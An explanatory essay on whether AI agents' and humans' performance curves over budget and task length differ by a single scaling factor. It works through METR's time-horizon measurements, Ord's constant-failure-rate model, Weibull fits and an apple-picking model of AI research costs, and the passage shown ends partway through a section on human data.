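# Do AI agent and human performance curves differ by a single rescaling?

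## What a single rescaling means

Suppose two translators can do the same work equally well, but the second charges a tenth as much. A rough version of a contract costs $200 from the first and $20 from the second, and a version fit to print costs $1,000 and $100. Dividing any of the first translator's prices by ten gives the second's, so "ten times cheaper" fully describes the difference. If the second translator instead charged $20 for the rough version and $1,500 for the printable one, "ten times cheaper" would be true only of the rough version, and no single number would describe the difference for both.

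Comparisons of people with AI agents often look like that price list. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools, such as a command line, to work through a task on its own in many steps. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and sometimes pay people to attempt the same tasks. The public tends to see the results as one figure, such as that the agent costs a tenth as much as a person, or is as good as a person on tasks a quarter as long. One figure can stand in for a whole performance curve only if the two curves differ by a single rescaling, meaning that the agent's curve is the human curve stretched or compressed along the horizontal axis by one factor.

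A single rescaling means something different for budget curves than for length curves. A budget curve shows how a worker's performance on a fixed task changes with the budget spent on it, while a length curve shows how the same worker's performance changes as tasks get longer.

### Budget curves

Write s(x) for the score that a worker reaches after spending x, with s_H for a person and s_A for an agent. The spending can be money, time or tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter and bill a model's use), but both workers need the same unit, which in practice usually means dollars. A single rescaling holds if there is one constant k such that, for every x,

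s_A(x) = s_H(kx).

If k = 10, an agent with $50 gets the same score as a person with $500. Multiplying by k adds log k on a logarithmic axis, so the agent's curve is the human curve shifted left by log k, with the same shape.

The cost ratio follows at once. Pick any target score S, and let x_H and x_A be the least that the person and the agent must spend to reach it. Then

s_H(kx_A) = s_A(x_A) = S, so kx_A = x_H,

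and therefore x_A / x_H = 1/k.

The cost ratio doesn't depend on S, so the agent costs 1/k of what the person costs whether the customer wants a passable result or an excellent one. For curves that keep rising, the converse also holds. If the cost ratio is 1/k at every score, the agent's curve must be s_H(kx), so a constant cost ratio is equivalent to a single rescaling.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, states this condition in a 2026 note on metrics of agent ability. One metric divides the human cost of a fixed score by the agent's cost, and this ratio stays the same across scores when the curves "differ only by a multiplicative horizontal rescaling". Because the human cost is on top, the cheaper translator would get a 10, not a 0.1. METR applies the same reasoning to successive AI models. If each new model only moved the curve to the left, the price of a fixed score would fully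 measure progress. The note gives some reason to doubt this, since new models often reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

Under a single rescaling, if k is above 1 and the human curve keeps rising, the agent is ahead at every budget and the two curves never cross. A finite "expenditure horizon", which METR (2026) defines as the dollar budget at which agent and human achieve equal improvement, therefore rules out a single rescaling.

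### Length curves

Write p(t) for the probability that a worker succeeds at a task that takes a skilled person time t. Here a single rescaling means that for one constant c, and for every t,

p_A(t) = p_H(t/c).

If c = 1/4, the agent succeeds at 15-minute tasks as often as a person succeeds at one-hour tasks. The time horizon at a given reliability is the task length at which the success rate equals that reliability. If the human horizon at reliability p is t_H, then p_A(ct_H) = p_H(t_H) = p, so the agent's horizon is ct_H. The agent's horizon is therefore c times the human's at every reliability level, including 50% and 80%.

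Human times define the task lengths, but people still have a length curve because those times come only from people who succeeded, and others tried the same tasks and failed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) paid their human participants for up to eight hours per task, so one would expect a 50% horizon near eight hours, but they calculated about an hour and a half. They consider the figure artificially low because their pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up and moving on. That explanation is reasonable, but it means p_H is the less reliable curve in any comparison, and its measured steepness is doubtful for the same reason.

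### How METR measures length and fits the curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from those that take a second or so, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, to those that take up to 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totalling 2,529 hours.

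For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete the task successfully, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, it counts as a one-hour task. Kwa and colleagues chose this average because human times are roughly log-normal and because it predicts the models' success better than the ordinary mean. But a few open-ended research tasks each count as eight hours long, and an agent passes one if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

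Discarding the failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that accounting for failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. Most of the human times for long tasks are also estimates. In the enlarged suite of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. An update in November 2026 added tasks with far longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

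Errors in the task lengths distort c only when they are proportionally larger at some lengths than at others. If all the times are three times too long, both horizons triple and their ratio stays the same. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt a handful of real software issues that the code's regular maintainers had already fixed. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, sixteen times as long. Another took 20 minutes and 113, less than six times as long, though the contractor's solution was not good enough to accept. These are too few issues to establish a pattern, but if the ratio generally shrinks as tasks get longer, switching from contractors' time to maintainers' time would stretch the horizontal axis unevenly. Two curves that differ by a single rescaling under one measure of time would then not do so under the other.

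Once the tasks have lengths, each agent attempts each task about eight times, every attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and a logistic regression finds the curve that fits best:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, since at t = h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The slope β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The model is adapted from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Kwa and colleagues set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time instead of inferring it from the answers, and they use one slope per agent instead of the standard one per question.

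To get the horizon at any reliability p, take natural logarithms throughout and solve for t:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, so t_p = h((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

At p = 0.5 the factor multiplying h is 1. At p = 0.8 it is (1/4)^(1/β), so an agent with β = 1 has an 80% horizon one quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between one sixth and one quarter as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

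Now divide the agent's horizon by the human one:

t_p,A / t_p,H = (h_A / h_H) × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β_A − 1/β_H).

The first factor is constant, and the second varies with p unless β_A = β_H, which makes its exponent zero. So on METR's model of success, agent and human differ by a single rescaling exactly when their slopes are equal, and c is then h_A / h_H. The same is true of two AI models. In a 2026 note on the modelling assumptions behind time horizons, METR compared a dozen or so ways of fitting the curves by how well each predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with one slope for all AI models, so in that fit any two AI models differ by a single rescaling. The fit did not include people.

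The β in these formulas is the slope per natural-log unit of task length, a factor of about 2.72, but METR quotes some slopes per doubling. Multiplying β by ln 2, about 0.69, gives the slope per doubling, so a slope of 0.5 per doubling is a β of 0.72. Putting 0.5 straight into the horizon formula would place the 80% horizon at a sixteenth of the 50% horizon instead of about a seventh. If the human slope is in one unit and the agent's is in the other, equal slopes will appear to differ by 44%.

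The mistake is easy to make because sources often omit the unit. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives the human curve a slope of −0.38 (negative because success falls with length), a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a success rate of 22% at 16 hours. Those last two figures imply a β of 0.55, which is equivalent to 0.38 per doubling of length, so the essay's slope must be per doubling. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a blog post about the same data, refitted a different slope, taken from Kwa and colleagues, and had to correct the numbers for the same reason. That slope, about −0.07, comes from a straight line through average success rates, so it is a drop of seven percentage points per doubling of length rather than a β.

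### Slopes, ceilings and domains

An invented example shows how a difference in slope affects a headline number. Suppose the human curve has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and β = 0.5, and the agent curve has a 50% horizon of three hours and β = 1.

| Success rate | Human horizon | Agent horizon | Agent ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6 minutes | 45 minutes | 8 |
| 50% | 90 minutes | 3 hours | 2 |
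| 33% | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1 |
| 20% | 24 hours | 12 hours | 0.5 |

"Twice the human horizon" is correct only at 50%. The agent is far ahead on short tasks, level with people at six hours and behind them after that. Two logistic curves always cross once if their slopes differ, and never cross if their slopes are equal, unless they coincide. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring progress by the crossing point, which is the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human participants. As the slopes approach each other, the crossing point moves towards infinity. A single rescaling with c above 1 is the limiting case, in which the agent is ahead at every length.

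A budget curve's ceiling is the score it approaches as spending grows. If an agent's ceiling is lower than a person's, a single rescaling also fails, because stretching a curve sideways cannot change its height. Suppose a person who spends x dollars scores 100x/(x + 1,000), which has a ceiling of 100. An agent with k = 10 would score 100x/(x + 100) and cost a tenth as much at every target. If that agent's ceiling were 60 instead, it would score 60x/(x + 100), and the cost ratio would no longer be constant. Scoring 30 points would cost $100 for the agent and $429 for the person, a ratio of 0.23. The ratio would rise to 0.5 at 50 points, and at 57 points the agent would cost more than the person, $1,900 against $1,326. The agent would never reach 60 points, which the person could reach for $1,500.

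Length curves can have ceilings too, since some workers occasionally fail even trivial tasks. METR's logistic curve doesn't allow for this, because it predicts near-certain success as tasks become very short. When an agent fails a few easy tasks, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower. METR's modelling note shows how large this effect can be, using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes could only improve its record, yet its fitted 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. An unequal slope in a published fit may therefore be the result of a ceiling. Either a ceiling or a true difference in slope would rule out a single rescaling, but they require different corrections.

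A single rescaling can fit exactly within each domain and still fail across the whole benchmark. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are programming and half are contract law. A person can complete any of them for $100, while an agent needs $5 for a programming task and $50 for a legal one. The person's cost is 20 times the agent's in programming and twice the agent's in law. When the two halves are pooled, the agent scores 50% on a budget of $5 per task and 100% on $50, while the person needs $100 per task for either score. The ratio of the agent's cost to the person's is therefore 0.05 at a score of 50% and 0.5 at 100%. The pooled curves appear to differ in shape, even though the agent's and the person's curves have the same shape within each domain.

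Horizons vary between sets of tasks, even within software. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source programs. The horizon on their own tasks was 7.8 times the horizon on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and 0.8 times for OpenAI's o1. Some of that spread comes from the benchmark's task lengths rather than the models, because the lengths are annotators' guesses. Four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Across all economically valuable work, METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude. Unless human horizons vary in the same proportion, a value of c is meaningful only for a stated domain.

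### Cost and difficulty

The factor k compares costs, whereas c compares the difficulty, measured in human time, of the tasks at which two workers succeed equally often. According to METR's results page, a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Pricing an expert at $143.61 an hour, Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what the person would have. An agent with c = 1/4 can therefore be much cheaper than a person on every task it is able to do, while an agent with c = 4 could cost more than the person it replaces.

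A length curve does depend on how much the agents can spend. Kwa and colleagues gave their agents enough tokens for success rates to level off, so each point on the length curve shows what an agent achieves near the flat end of its budget curve, but not how much it had to spend to get there.

Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. If difficulty for people rises with time in the same uneven way, a fixed gap in ability between person and agent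 would produce a large c at some reliability levels and a small one at others.

The numbers k and c are equal in a special case. Suppose that a person's chance of success depends only on the budget divided by the length of the task, so that doubling the budget exactly makes up for doubling the length, and that a dollar spent on an agent achieves as much as k dollars spent on the person. Given the same budget, the agent then succeeds at tasks of length t as often as the person does at tasks of length t/k, so c = k. Neither definition guarantees that budget and length trade off this way. That depends on how spending affects the chance of success, which requires a model of the work.

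## What models of work predict

### Budget divided by length

The factors k and c are equal when success depends only on the budget divided by the length of the task. In that case, a person's chance of success is F(x/t), where x is the budget, t is the length and F is any increasing function. The agent's chance is F(kx/t), since each dollar spent on the agent does as much as k dollars spent on a person.

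Both kinds of rescaling follow. For a fixed task, the budget curves satisfy

s_A(x) = F(kx/t) = s_H(kx).

For a fixed budget, the length curves satisfy

p_A(t) = F(kx/t) = F(x/(t/k)) = p_H(t/k),

so c = k.

If the person has a budget x_H and the agent has a different budget x_A, the length factor becomes c = k × x_A/x_H. An agent that is ten times as efficient as the person but has a tenth of the budget has c = 1. METR limited people's hours and agents' tokens, so a value of c estimated from its data depends partly on how large each limit was.

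This result holds for any shape of F and any scale of the scores. If s_A(x) = s_H(kx), applying the same function to both sides keeps them equal, so it doesn't matter whether a researcher reports accuracy or the logarithm of the error rate. Vertical comparisons do depend on the scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cheap AI model eventually catches up with an expensive one on any score that has an upper limit, but may never catch up on a related measure that has no limit, such as the number of nines in its reliability.

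METR's own results count against this model, at least for agents. As the budget grows, F(x/t) approaches the same limit for every t, so with enough money an agent should do as well on long tasks as on short ones. Yet METR's agents failed far more often on long tasks, even at budgets where their success curves were nearly flat. Either their success rates were still rising too slowly to notice, or long tasks contain some difficulty that more spending on these agents could not overcome.

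### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of length curves that leaves money out altogether. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, where a minute means the amount of work a person does in a minute, however long the agent takes over it. The result is exponential decline, as in radioactive decay:

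p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Such a curve would arise if a task were a long chain of subtasks and failure at any one of them ruined the whole task. An hour's work would then carry the same risk of failure however it was divided, whether into six ten-minute tasks or into one 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. An agent that often noticed and repaired its own mistakes would not fit this model, because an early error would no longer ruin the whole task.

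If people also fail at a constant rate, then

p_A(t) = 2^(−t/h_A) = p_H(t × h_H/h_A),

which is a single rescaling with c = h_A/h_H. The curve has only one parameter, so nothing else about it can differ between workers. Everyone's 80% horizon is 0.32 times their 50% horizon, their 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and their 99% horizon about a seventieth.

The factor c also has a simple meaning here. If each step of a task fails independently with probability ε, the longest task that a worker completes with probability q has

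n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

steps, a formula that Fogelson and colleagues take from Sinha and colleagues. A worker who fails at 1% of steps has a 50% horizon of 69 steps and an 80% horizon of 22. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% raises them to 693 and 223. Ten times fewer errors mean tasks ten times as long at either level of reliability.

None of this makes the cost ratio constant. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and has a half-life of eight hours, while an agent costs $5 per human-hour of work and has a half-life of one hour. The agent's price is plausible, because the essay *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* assumes 50 to 120 agent steps per human-hour at $0.02 to $0.55 each, or $1 to $66 in total. Suppose also that someone can recognise a success, that retries are independent, and that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one. Then the expected cost of a success is the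 cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, a measure METR discusses as "cost-of-pass".

| Task length | Person's cost per success | Agent's cost per success | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $109 | $10 | 0.09 |
| 4 hours | $566 | $320 | 0.57 |
| 8 hours | $1,600 | $10,240 | 6.4 |

The length curves differ by a single rescaling, with c = 1/8 at every reliability level, but the agent still goes from eleven times cheaper than the human to six times more expensive. Real agents may do better than this, because an attempt that goes wrong early can also stop early.

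A group's success rate can also depart from the exponential curve when every member's follows it. Ord raises this as a possible reason why METR's human curve falls more slowly than a constant rate allows. Suppose half the people in a study have a half-life of one hour and the rest have one of eight hours. The group's 50% horizon is about 2.4 hours. On 12-hour tasks the group succeeds 18% of the time, with nearly all the successes coming from the stronger half, whereas a single half-life of 2.4 hours would give 3%. If that group were compared with one AI model, the human and AI curves would appear to differ in shape because the human sample is more varied.

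### Failure rates that change with length

The obvious next step is to let the failure rate rise or fall. Hamilton (2026) did this with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

p(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ).

The scale τ stretches the curve sideways, and the Weibull shape κ determines how the failure rate changes over time. With κ = 1 the rate is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. With κ above 1 the rate rises, as it does for parts that wear out. With κ below 1 it falls, so a worker who has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than they were in the first.

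Solving for the horizon at reliability p gives t_p = τ(−ln p)^(1/κ), and the ratio between two workers is

t_p,A / t_p,H = (τ_A/τ_H) × (−ln p)^(1/κ_A − 1/κ_H).

As with the slopes of two logistic curves, the ratio of the agent's horizon to the person's, c, is the same at every reliability only if their shape parameters, κ, are equal. Hamilton's fits put κ at about 0.37 for people and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. If an agent with κ = 0.6 and a person with κ = 0.37 both had a 50% horizon of one hour, the agent's 80% horizon would be about 9 minutes and the person's about 3. At 20%, the agent's horizon would be about 4 hours and the person's nearly 10. So c would fall from 3.2 at 80% reliability to 0.4 at 20%, and the person would be more reliable on the long tasks.

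Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after reading Hamilton's analysis. A declining rate does not in itself count against a single rescaling, which requires only that people and agents have the same κ. If κ were 0.6 for every worker, failure rates would fall for everyone as a task went on, and all the curves would still be stretched copies of one another.

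It is less clear what would explain a gap in κ. Hamilton suggests that people correct errors better than agents do, so anyone who survives the first few minutes rarely fails later. But mixing workers with different constant failure rates also produces a falling failure rate, as in the group with two half-lives, and so does mixing tasks that vary in difficulty per minute. The data also compare short tasks with long ones, rather than the early minutes of an attempt with the late ones, a limitation Hamilton partly acknowledges. Some long tasks are easy, so a low κ could reflect which long tasks the researchers chose.

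### Picking apples

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR built a model of budget curves to explain why agents seem to make quick improvements to algorithms and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat the undiscovered improvements as apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple. The agent is a short robot, cheap to run, that can reach only a share λ of them. Each worker finds unpicked apples within reach at a constant rate per dollar, r_H for the person and r_A for the agent. After spending x_H on the person and x_A on the agent, the share of apples left is

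λ exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) exp(−r_H x_H).

Setting one budget to zero shows what the other worker picks alone:

s_H(x) = 1 − exp(−r_H x) and s_A(x) = λ(1 − exp(−r_A x)).

The agent's curve also fits a benchmark of pass-or-fail tasks that the agent retries until it succeeds, if it can solve a share λ of them and those tasks are equally hard.

If λ = 1, the agent's curve is exactly s_H(kx) with k = r_A/r_H, so the model gives a single rescaling. If λ is below 1, the agent leads at first, provided λr_A is greater than r_H, and then approaches a ceiling of λ while the person continues upwards. The cost ratio at a score S is

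x_A/x_H = (r_H/r_A) × ln(1 − S/λ) / ln(1 − S).

Suppose an agent searches ten times as fast per dollar as a person but can reach half the tree, so r_A/r_H = 10 and λ = 0.5. Suppose also that the person must spend $693 to pick half of all the apples.

| Score | Person's cost | Agent's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $105 | $22 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | $511 | $161 | 0.32 |
| 0.49 | $673 | $391 | 0.58 |
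| 0.5 or more | $693 or more | impossible | infinite |

Although the robot is ten times as fast, the cost ratio is never as low as 0.1. It is 0.2 even for the first apples, because half the apples are above the robot's head. The ratio also changes little over most of the range, which makes the assumption hard to test. A researcher who set targets between 0.1 and 0.4 would see it rise from 0.21 to 0.32, and with noisy data might report that the agent costs about a quarter as much as a person. The researcher could not tell from those results that the agent cannot reach a target of 0.5.

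The average cost ratio can also mislead a customer who is able to use both workers. Cunningham and Shetty show that the best plan is to pay for the agent until its next dollar is worth no more than the person's, and then to switch. The switch comes at

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln(λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)),

which is $220 in the example. By then the agent has picked 44% of the apples, which would have cost $588 by hand. It is still well under half the price of a person on average, but its next dollar achieves no more than a dollar spent on the person.

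METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) uses the model to explain why running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000. After the $220 of agent work in the example, only a tenth of the remaining apples are low enough for the robot to reach. A second agent of the same kind therefore starts with no advantage over a person, and its cost ratio for the first new apples is 1 instead of 0.2. Earlier human work doesn't have this effect, because people pick high and low apples at the same rate and leave the proportions unchanged. In this model, the cost ratio depends on the state of the tree as well as on the agent and the person, so it changes after other agents have picked from the tree.

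It is a strong assumption that people find high apples as easily as low ones. If they also slowed down on the high branches, the human curve would bend over too and the agent's lead would last longer. Cunningham and Shetty also allow for robots that can reach everything people can and more. Such an agent's cost ratio would fall towards zero as the target approaches the most that people can achieve, so the rescaling would fail in the opposite direction.

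Whether a single number becomes more adequate as AI improves depends on which parameter improves. Faster search raises r_A but doesn't change the ceiling. Longer reach raises λ and, up to λ = 1, brings the agent's curve closer to a stretched copy of the person's. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute separated these effects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by running each model five times on every task in six benchmarks. Later models could solve a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks. On four of the six, they also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. In the apple model's terms, λ has risen more consistently than r_A.

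### Parallel lines that flatten

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, plots the 50% time horizon against the maximum budget per task, with both axes logarithmic. The length of a task is the time in which half of a reference group of people would finish it. The human line is therefore straight by definition, because twice the money buys twice the hours, which is enough to complete a task twice as long. Greenblatt expects an agent's line to run roughly parallel to the human one at first and then flatten. For more capable models, the line shifts slightly to the left and, more importantly, stays parallel for longer.

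Greenblatt drew the lines with invented data, so their shape is a conjecture. The first part of the conjecture is the budget-divided-by-length model with an end point. Where the lines are parallel, an agent costs the same fraction of the human price on every task. A complete description needs that fraction and the task length at which the parallel stretch ends. Such a stretch is plausible. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* observes that harder tasks often inherently take more steps, and the cost of an agent that writes out each step will rise roughly in proportion to the task's length. However, the lines cover only 50% reliability, and two workers could have parallel lines at 50% but different cost ratios at 90%.

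Ord replied that the early stretch in METR's data looked steeper than the human line. By eye, the horizon of some models grew as the fifth power of spending or faster, so doubling the budget would let them complete tasks at least 32 times as long. If so, agents become cheaper relative to people as tasks get longer, until the line flattens, and no part of the line is a simple rescaling of the human one. Greenblatt answered that METR had produced those curves by cutting runs off early. An agent that leaves an essential part of the work until near the end of its budget appears incapable at every smaller budget, even if it could have worked differently with less to spend. Ord accepted the point. The slope of the early stretch therefore remains unknown until someone measures agents set up for small budgets. The exchange is part of a wider dispute about whether agents' costs per human-hour are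 rising.

A reader of Greenblatt's essay argued that much of a senior engineer's work is working out what the task is, and that knowing the code, the users and the organisation lets the engineer discard bad approaches early. An agent without that knowledge explores more dead ends as tasks grow, so its costs may rise faster than task length. By this argument, the agent and human curves would run parallel over a shorter range in ordinary jobs than on benchmarks whose tasks come with exact instructions.

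### Cheaply or not at all

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents face an abrupt limit. On this view, agents can broadly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, with few tasks in between. The same is true of each apple in the apple model, which the robot either finds at a tenth of the human cost or never finds. The cost ratio for the whole tree still rises smoothly from 0.2, because the person comes across both apples the robot can find and apples it can't, while the robot has to hunt for the last few within its reach. A ratio that rises gradually across a benchmark is therefore compatible with an abrupt limit on each task.

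Cunningham separates this claim from two others, that agents have a lower ceiling than people and that their returns have a lower elasticity at every level of spending. Elasticity is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. A firm that chooses its spending E to maximise value V minus E stops when the last dollar spent adds one dollar of value, at which point the elasticity equals E/V. If the elasticity is 0.2 for agents and 0.8 for people, the firm gets $5 of value per dollar spent on agents and $1.25 per dollar spent on people. Its budget would then greatly understate how much it depends on agents. This argument assumes that agents and people add value separately.

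Cunningham thinks the elasticity claim is the most useful of the three because researchers can test it without spending enormous sums. But that test doesn't show whether the curves differ by a single rescaling. In the apple model with λ = 1 and r_A/r_H = 10, the rescaling is exact, yet when each spends $100 at the example's prices, the person's elasticity is 0.95 and the agent's is 0.58 because the agent is further along the same curve. Elasticities should instead be compared at equal scores, where a single rescaling requires them to be equal. With λ = 0.5, at a score of 0.4, the person's elasticity is 0.77 and the agent's is 0.40, so a single rescaling doesn't hold.

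Greenblatt makes an exception that conflicts with Cunningham's generalisation. On tasks whose results are easy to check, such as formal proofs or making a program run faster, Greenblatt expects a wide range in which more spending still helps but at a poor rate, perhaps eight times the computing for twice the horizon. Each doubling of task length would then multiply the agent's cost relative to a person's by four. If an agent costs a twentieth as much as a person on tasks of up to ten hours, it would cost a fifth as much on 20-hour tasks and four fifths as much on 40-hour tasks.

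| Task length | Person's cost | Agent's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $50 | 0.05 |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $400 | 0.2 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $3,200 | 0.8 |
| 80 hours | $8,000 | $25,600 | 3.2 |

The 80-hour task is what Cunningham says is rare: one that the agent can do, but only for more than a person would charge.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why checking matters so much in software engineering (SWE). An agent can write tests and then spend a very large budget improving its program against them. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them and few ruin the project. The post estimates that horizons on easily checked software tasks that need little originality are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. If an agent can't easily tell that it has gone wrong, more spending may only take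 it further in the wrong direction. Cunningham and Greenblatt could therefore both be right, but about different kinds of work.

### What would tell the models apart

The most informative experiment would give agents ten times the money on tasks long enough that they usually fail. If success depends only on budget divided by task length, the 50% horizon should become ten times as long. If Greenblatt's lower rate of return holds, it should become about 2.2 times as long, and if agents have hit a true ceiling, it should hardly change. The result is likely to vary by subject. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, but had levelled off within 16,000 tokens on the medical questions of HealthBench.

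Costs for individual tasks would show whether agents reach their limit abruptly or gradually, which pooled scores cannot show. Cunningham's generalisation implies that agents can solve most tasks either for far less than humans cost or not at any budget, with few tasks in between. Greenblatt's exception implies that the ratio of agent cost to human cost varies continuously from below 1 to above it, at least among tasks that are easy to check.

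The decisive test of the apple model is to have a fresh agent take over from an exhausted one. The model predicts that the fresh agent will add little, whereas a person who takes over will continue to remove the same fraction of the remaining inefficiency per dollar as before. For the length curves, repeated attempts by the same people at tasks of many lengths would show whether each person's failure rate falls or only the group's does. If each person's curve were exponential, the low human κ would result from pooling, and a single rescaling might relate one person's curve to one agent's even though the pooled data appear to rule it out.

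## Evidence from success rates on tasks of different length

Hamilton, Ord and the other analysts who have compared how human and agent success rates change with task length all used the same human data, the attempts that METR gathered for its original 170 tasks. The human curve is based on far fewer attempts than the agent curve, because people are expensive to hire and remember the answer, while an agent can repeat a task many times cheaply. Any conclusion about whether the two curves have the same shape therefore depends mostly on the quality of the human data.

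### METR's human attempts

Kwa and colleagues pooled attempts by two groups. Outside contractors made 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more and succeeded in 286 (51%). METR employees made the other 249 attempts, at 66 tasks lasting one to 30 seconds, and succeeded in 236 (95%). The high success rates on the shortest tasks and the lower rates on longer ones therefore come from different people working under different rules.

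The contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. A program scored each attempt. A contractor succeeded by reaching a target score, and METR later applied the same target to the agents. METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other contractors.

Seven machine-learning research tasks had different rules. People had eight hours to get the highest score they could, with AI tools allowed, and the pass mark was their own average score. Roughly half of any group beats its own average, so people would pass these tasks about half the time whatever their ability. METR's fitted human curve predicts a 29% success rate at eight hours, so any of these attempts included in the fit raise the curve for long tasks.

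The pay scheme rewarded giving up, which probably lowered human success rates, but for a single rescaling it matters more whether flaws like this changed the steepness of the curve. Giving up saves a contractor more time on a long task than on a short one, so the pay scheme would lower success rates more on long tasks and make the curve too steep. METR's handling of the shortest tasks would also make it too steep, by raising success rates on those tasks. METR dropped five of an initial 71 because more than one employee had failed them, and on fill-in-the-blank questions it let employees keep trying until they got the answer or chose to skip.

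A circularity in the method has the opposite effect. METR takes a task's length from the people who completed it, so the same attempts determine both the task's length and its human success rate. Suppose two tasks would each take a competent engineer four hours, and four contractors attempt each one. All four complete the first task, but on the second, one gets lucky and finishes in an hour while the other three give up. METR's method lists the second task as one hour long, with a human success rate of 25%. The three failures are therefore counted at one hour instead of four, which makes the human curve look flatter than it is. The same mislabelling affects the agents' curves, but only to the extent that agents fail the tasks on which people gave up.

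ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks. This would raise human success on long tasks and again make the human curve too flat, but ErnestScribbler could not test it without more data from METR. By the same analysis, a systematic error in task lengths as large as the typical spread between people would move the agents' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ratio of agent to human horizons would change only if the error were larger at some lengths than at others.

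Data are also sparse near the 50% horizons, where they matter most. The human horizon of 98 minutes and the 137-minute horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 both fall between one and four hours, a range in which *how to game the metr plot* counts just 14 tasks in the original suite. Few tasks last between 15 seconds and four minutes, and Kwa and colleagues noticed that models' success rates jump between tasks that last seconds and longer ones. A logistic curve fitted across that gap partly measures the difference in success rates between two collections of tasks.

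Even well-measured lengths of short tasks need careful interpretation. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A person or model whose horizon falls in that range will tend to have a shallow fitted slope for reasons unrelated to skill, so it is safer to compare people with GPT-5, whose horizon is close to theirs, than with a model whose horizon is a few minutes.

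### Different shapes

Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull and a logistic curve to the human results and to each AI model's results. The Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for another seven, and a joint analysis of all the data slightly favoured the logistic. The Weibull shape parameter κ was below 1 for people and all the AI models, at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models.

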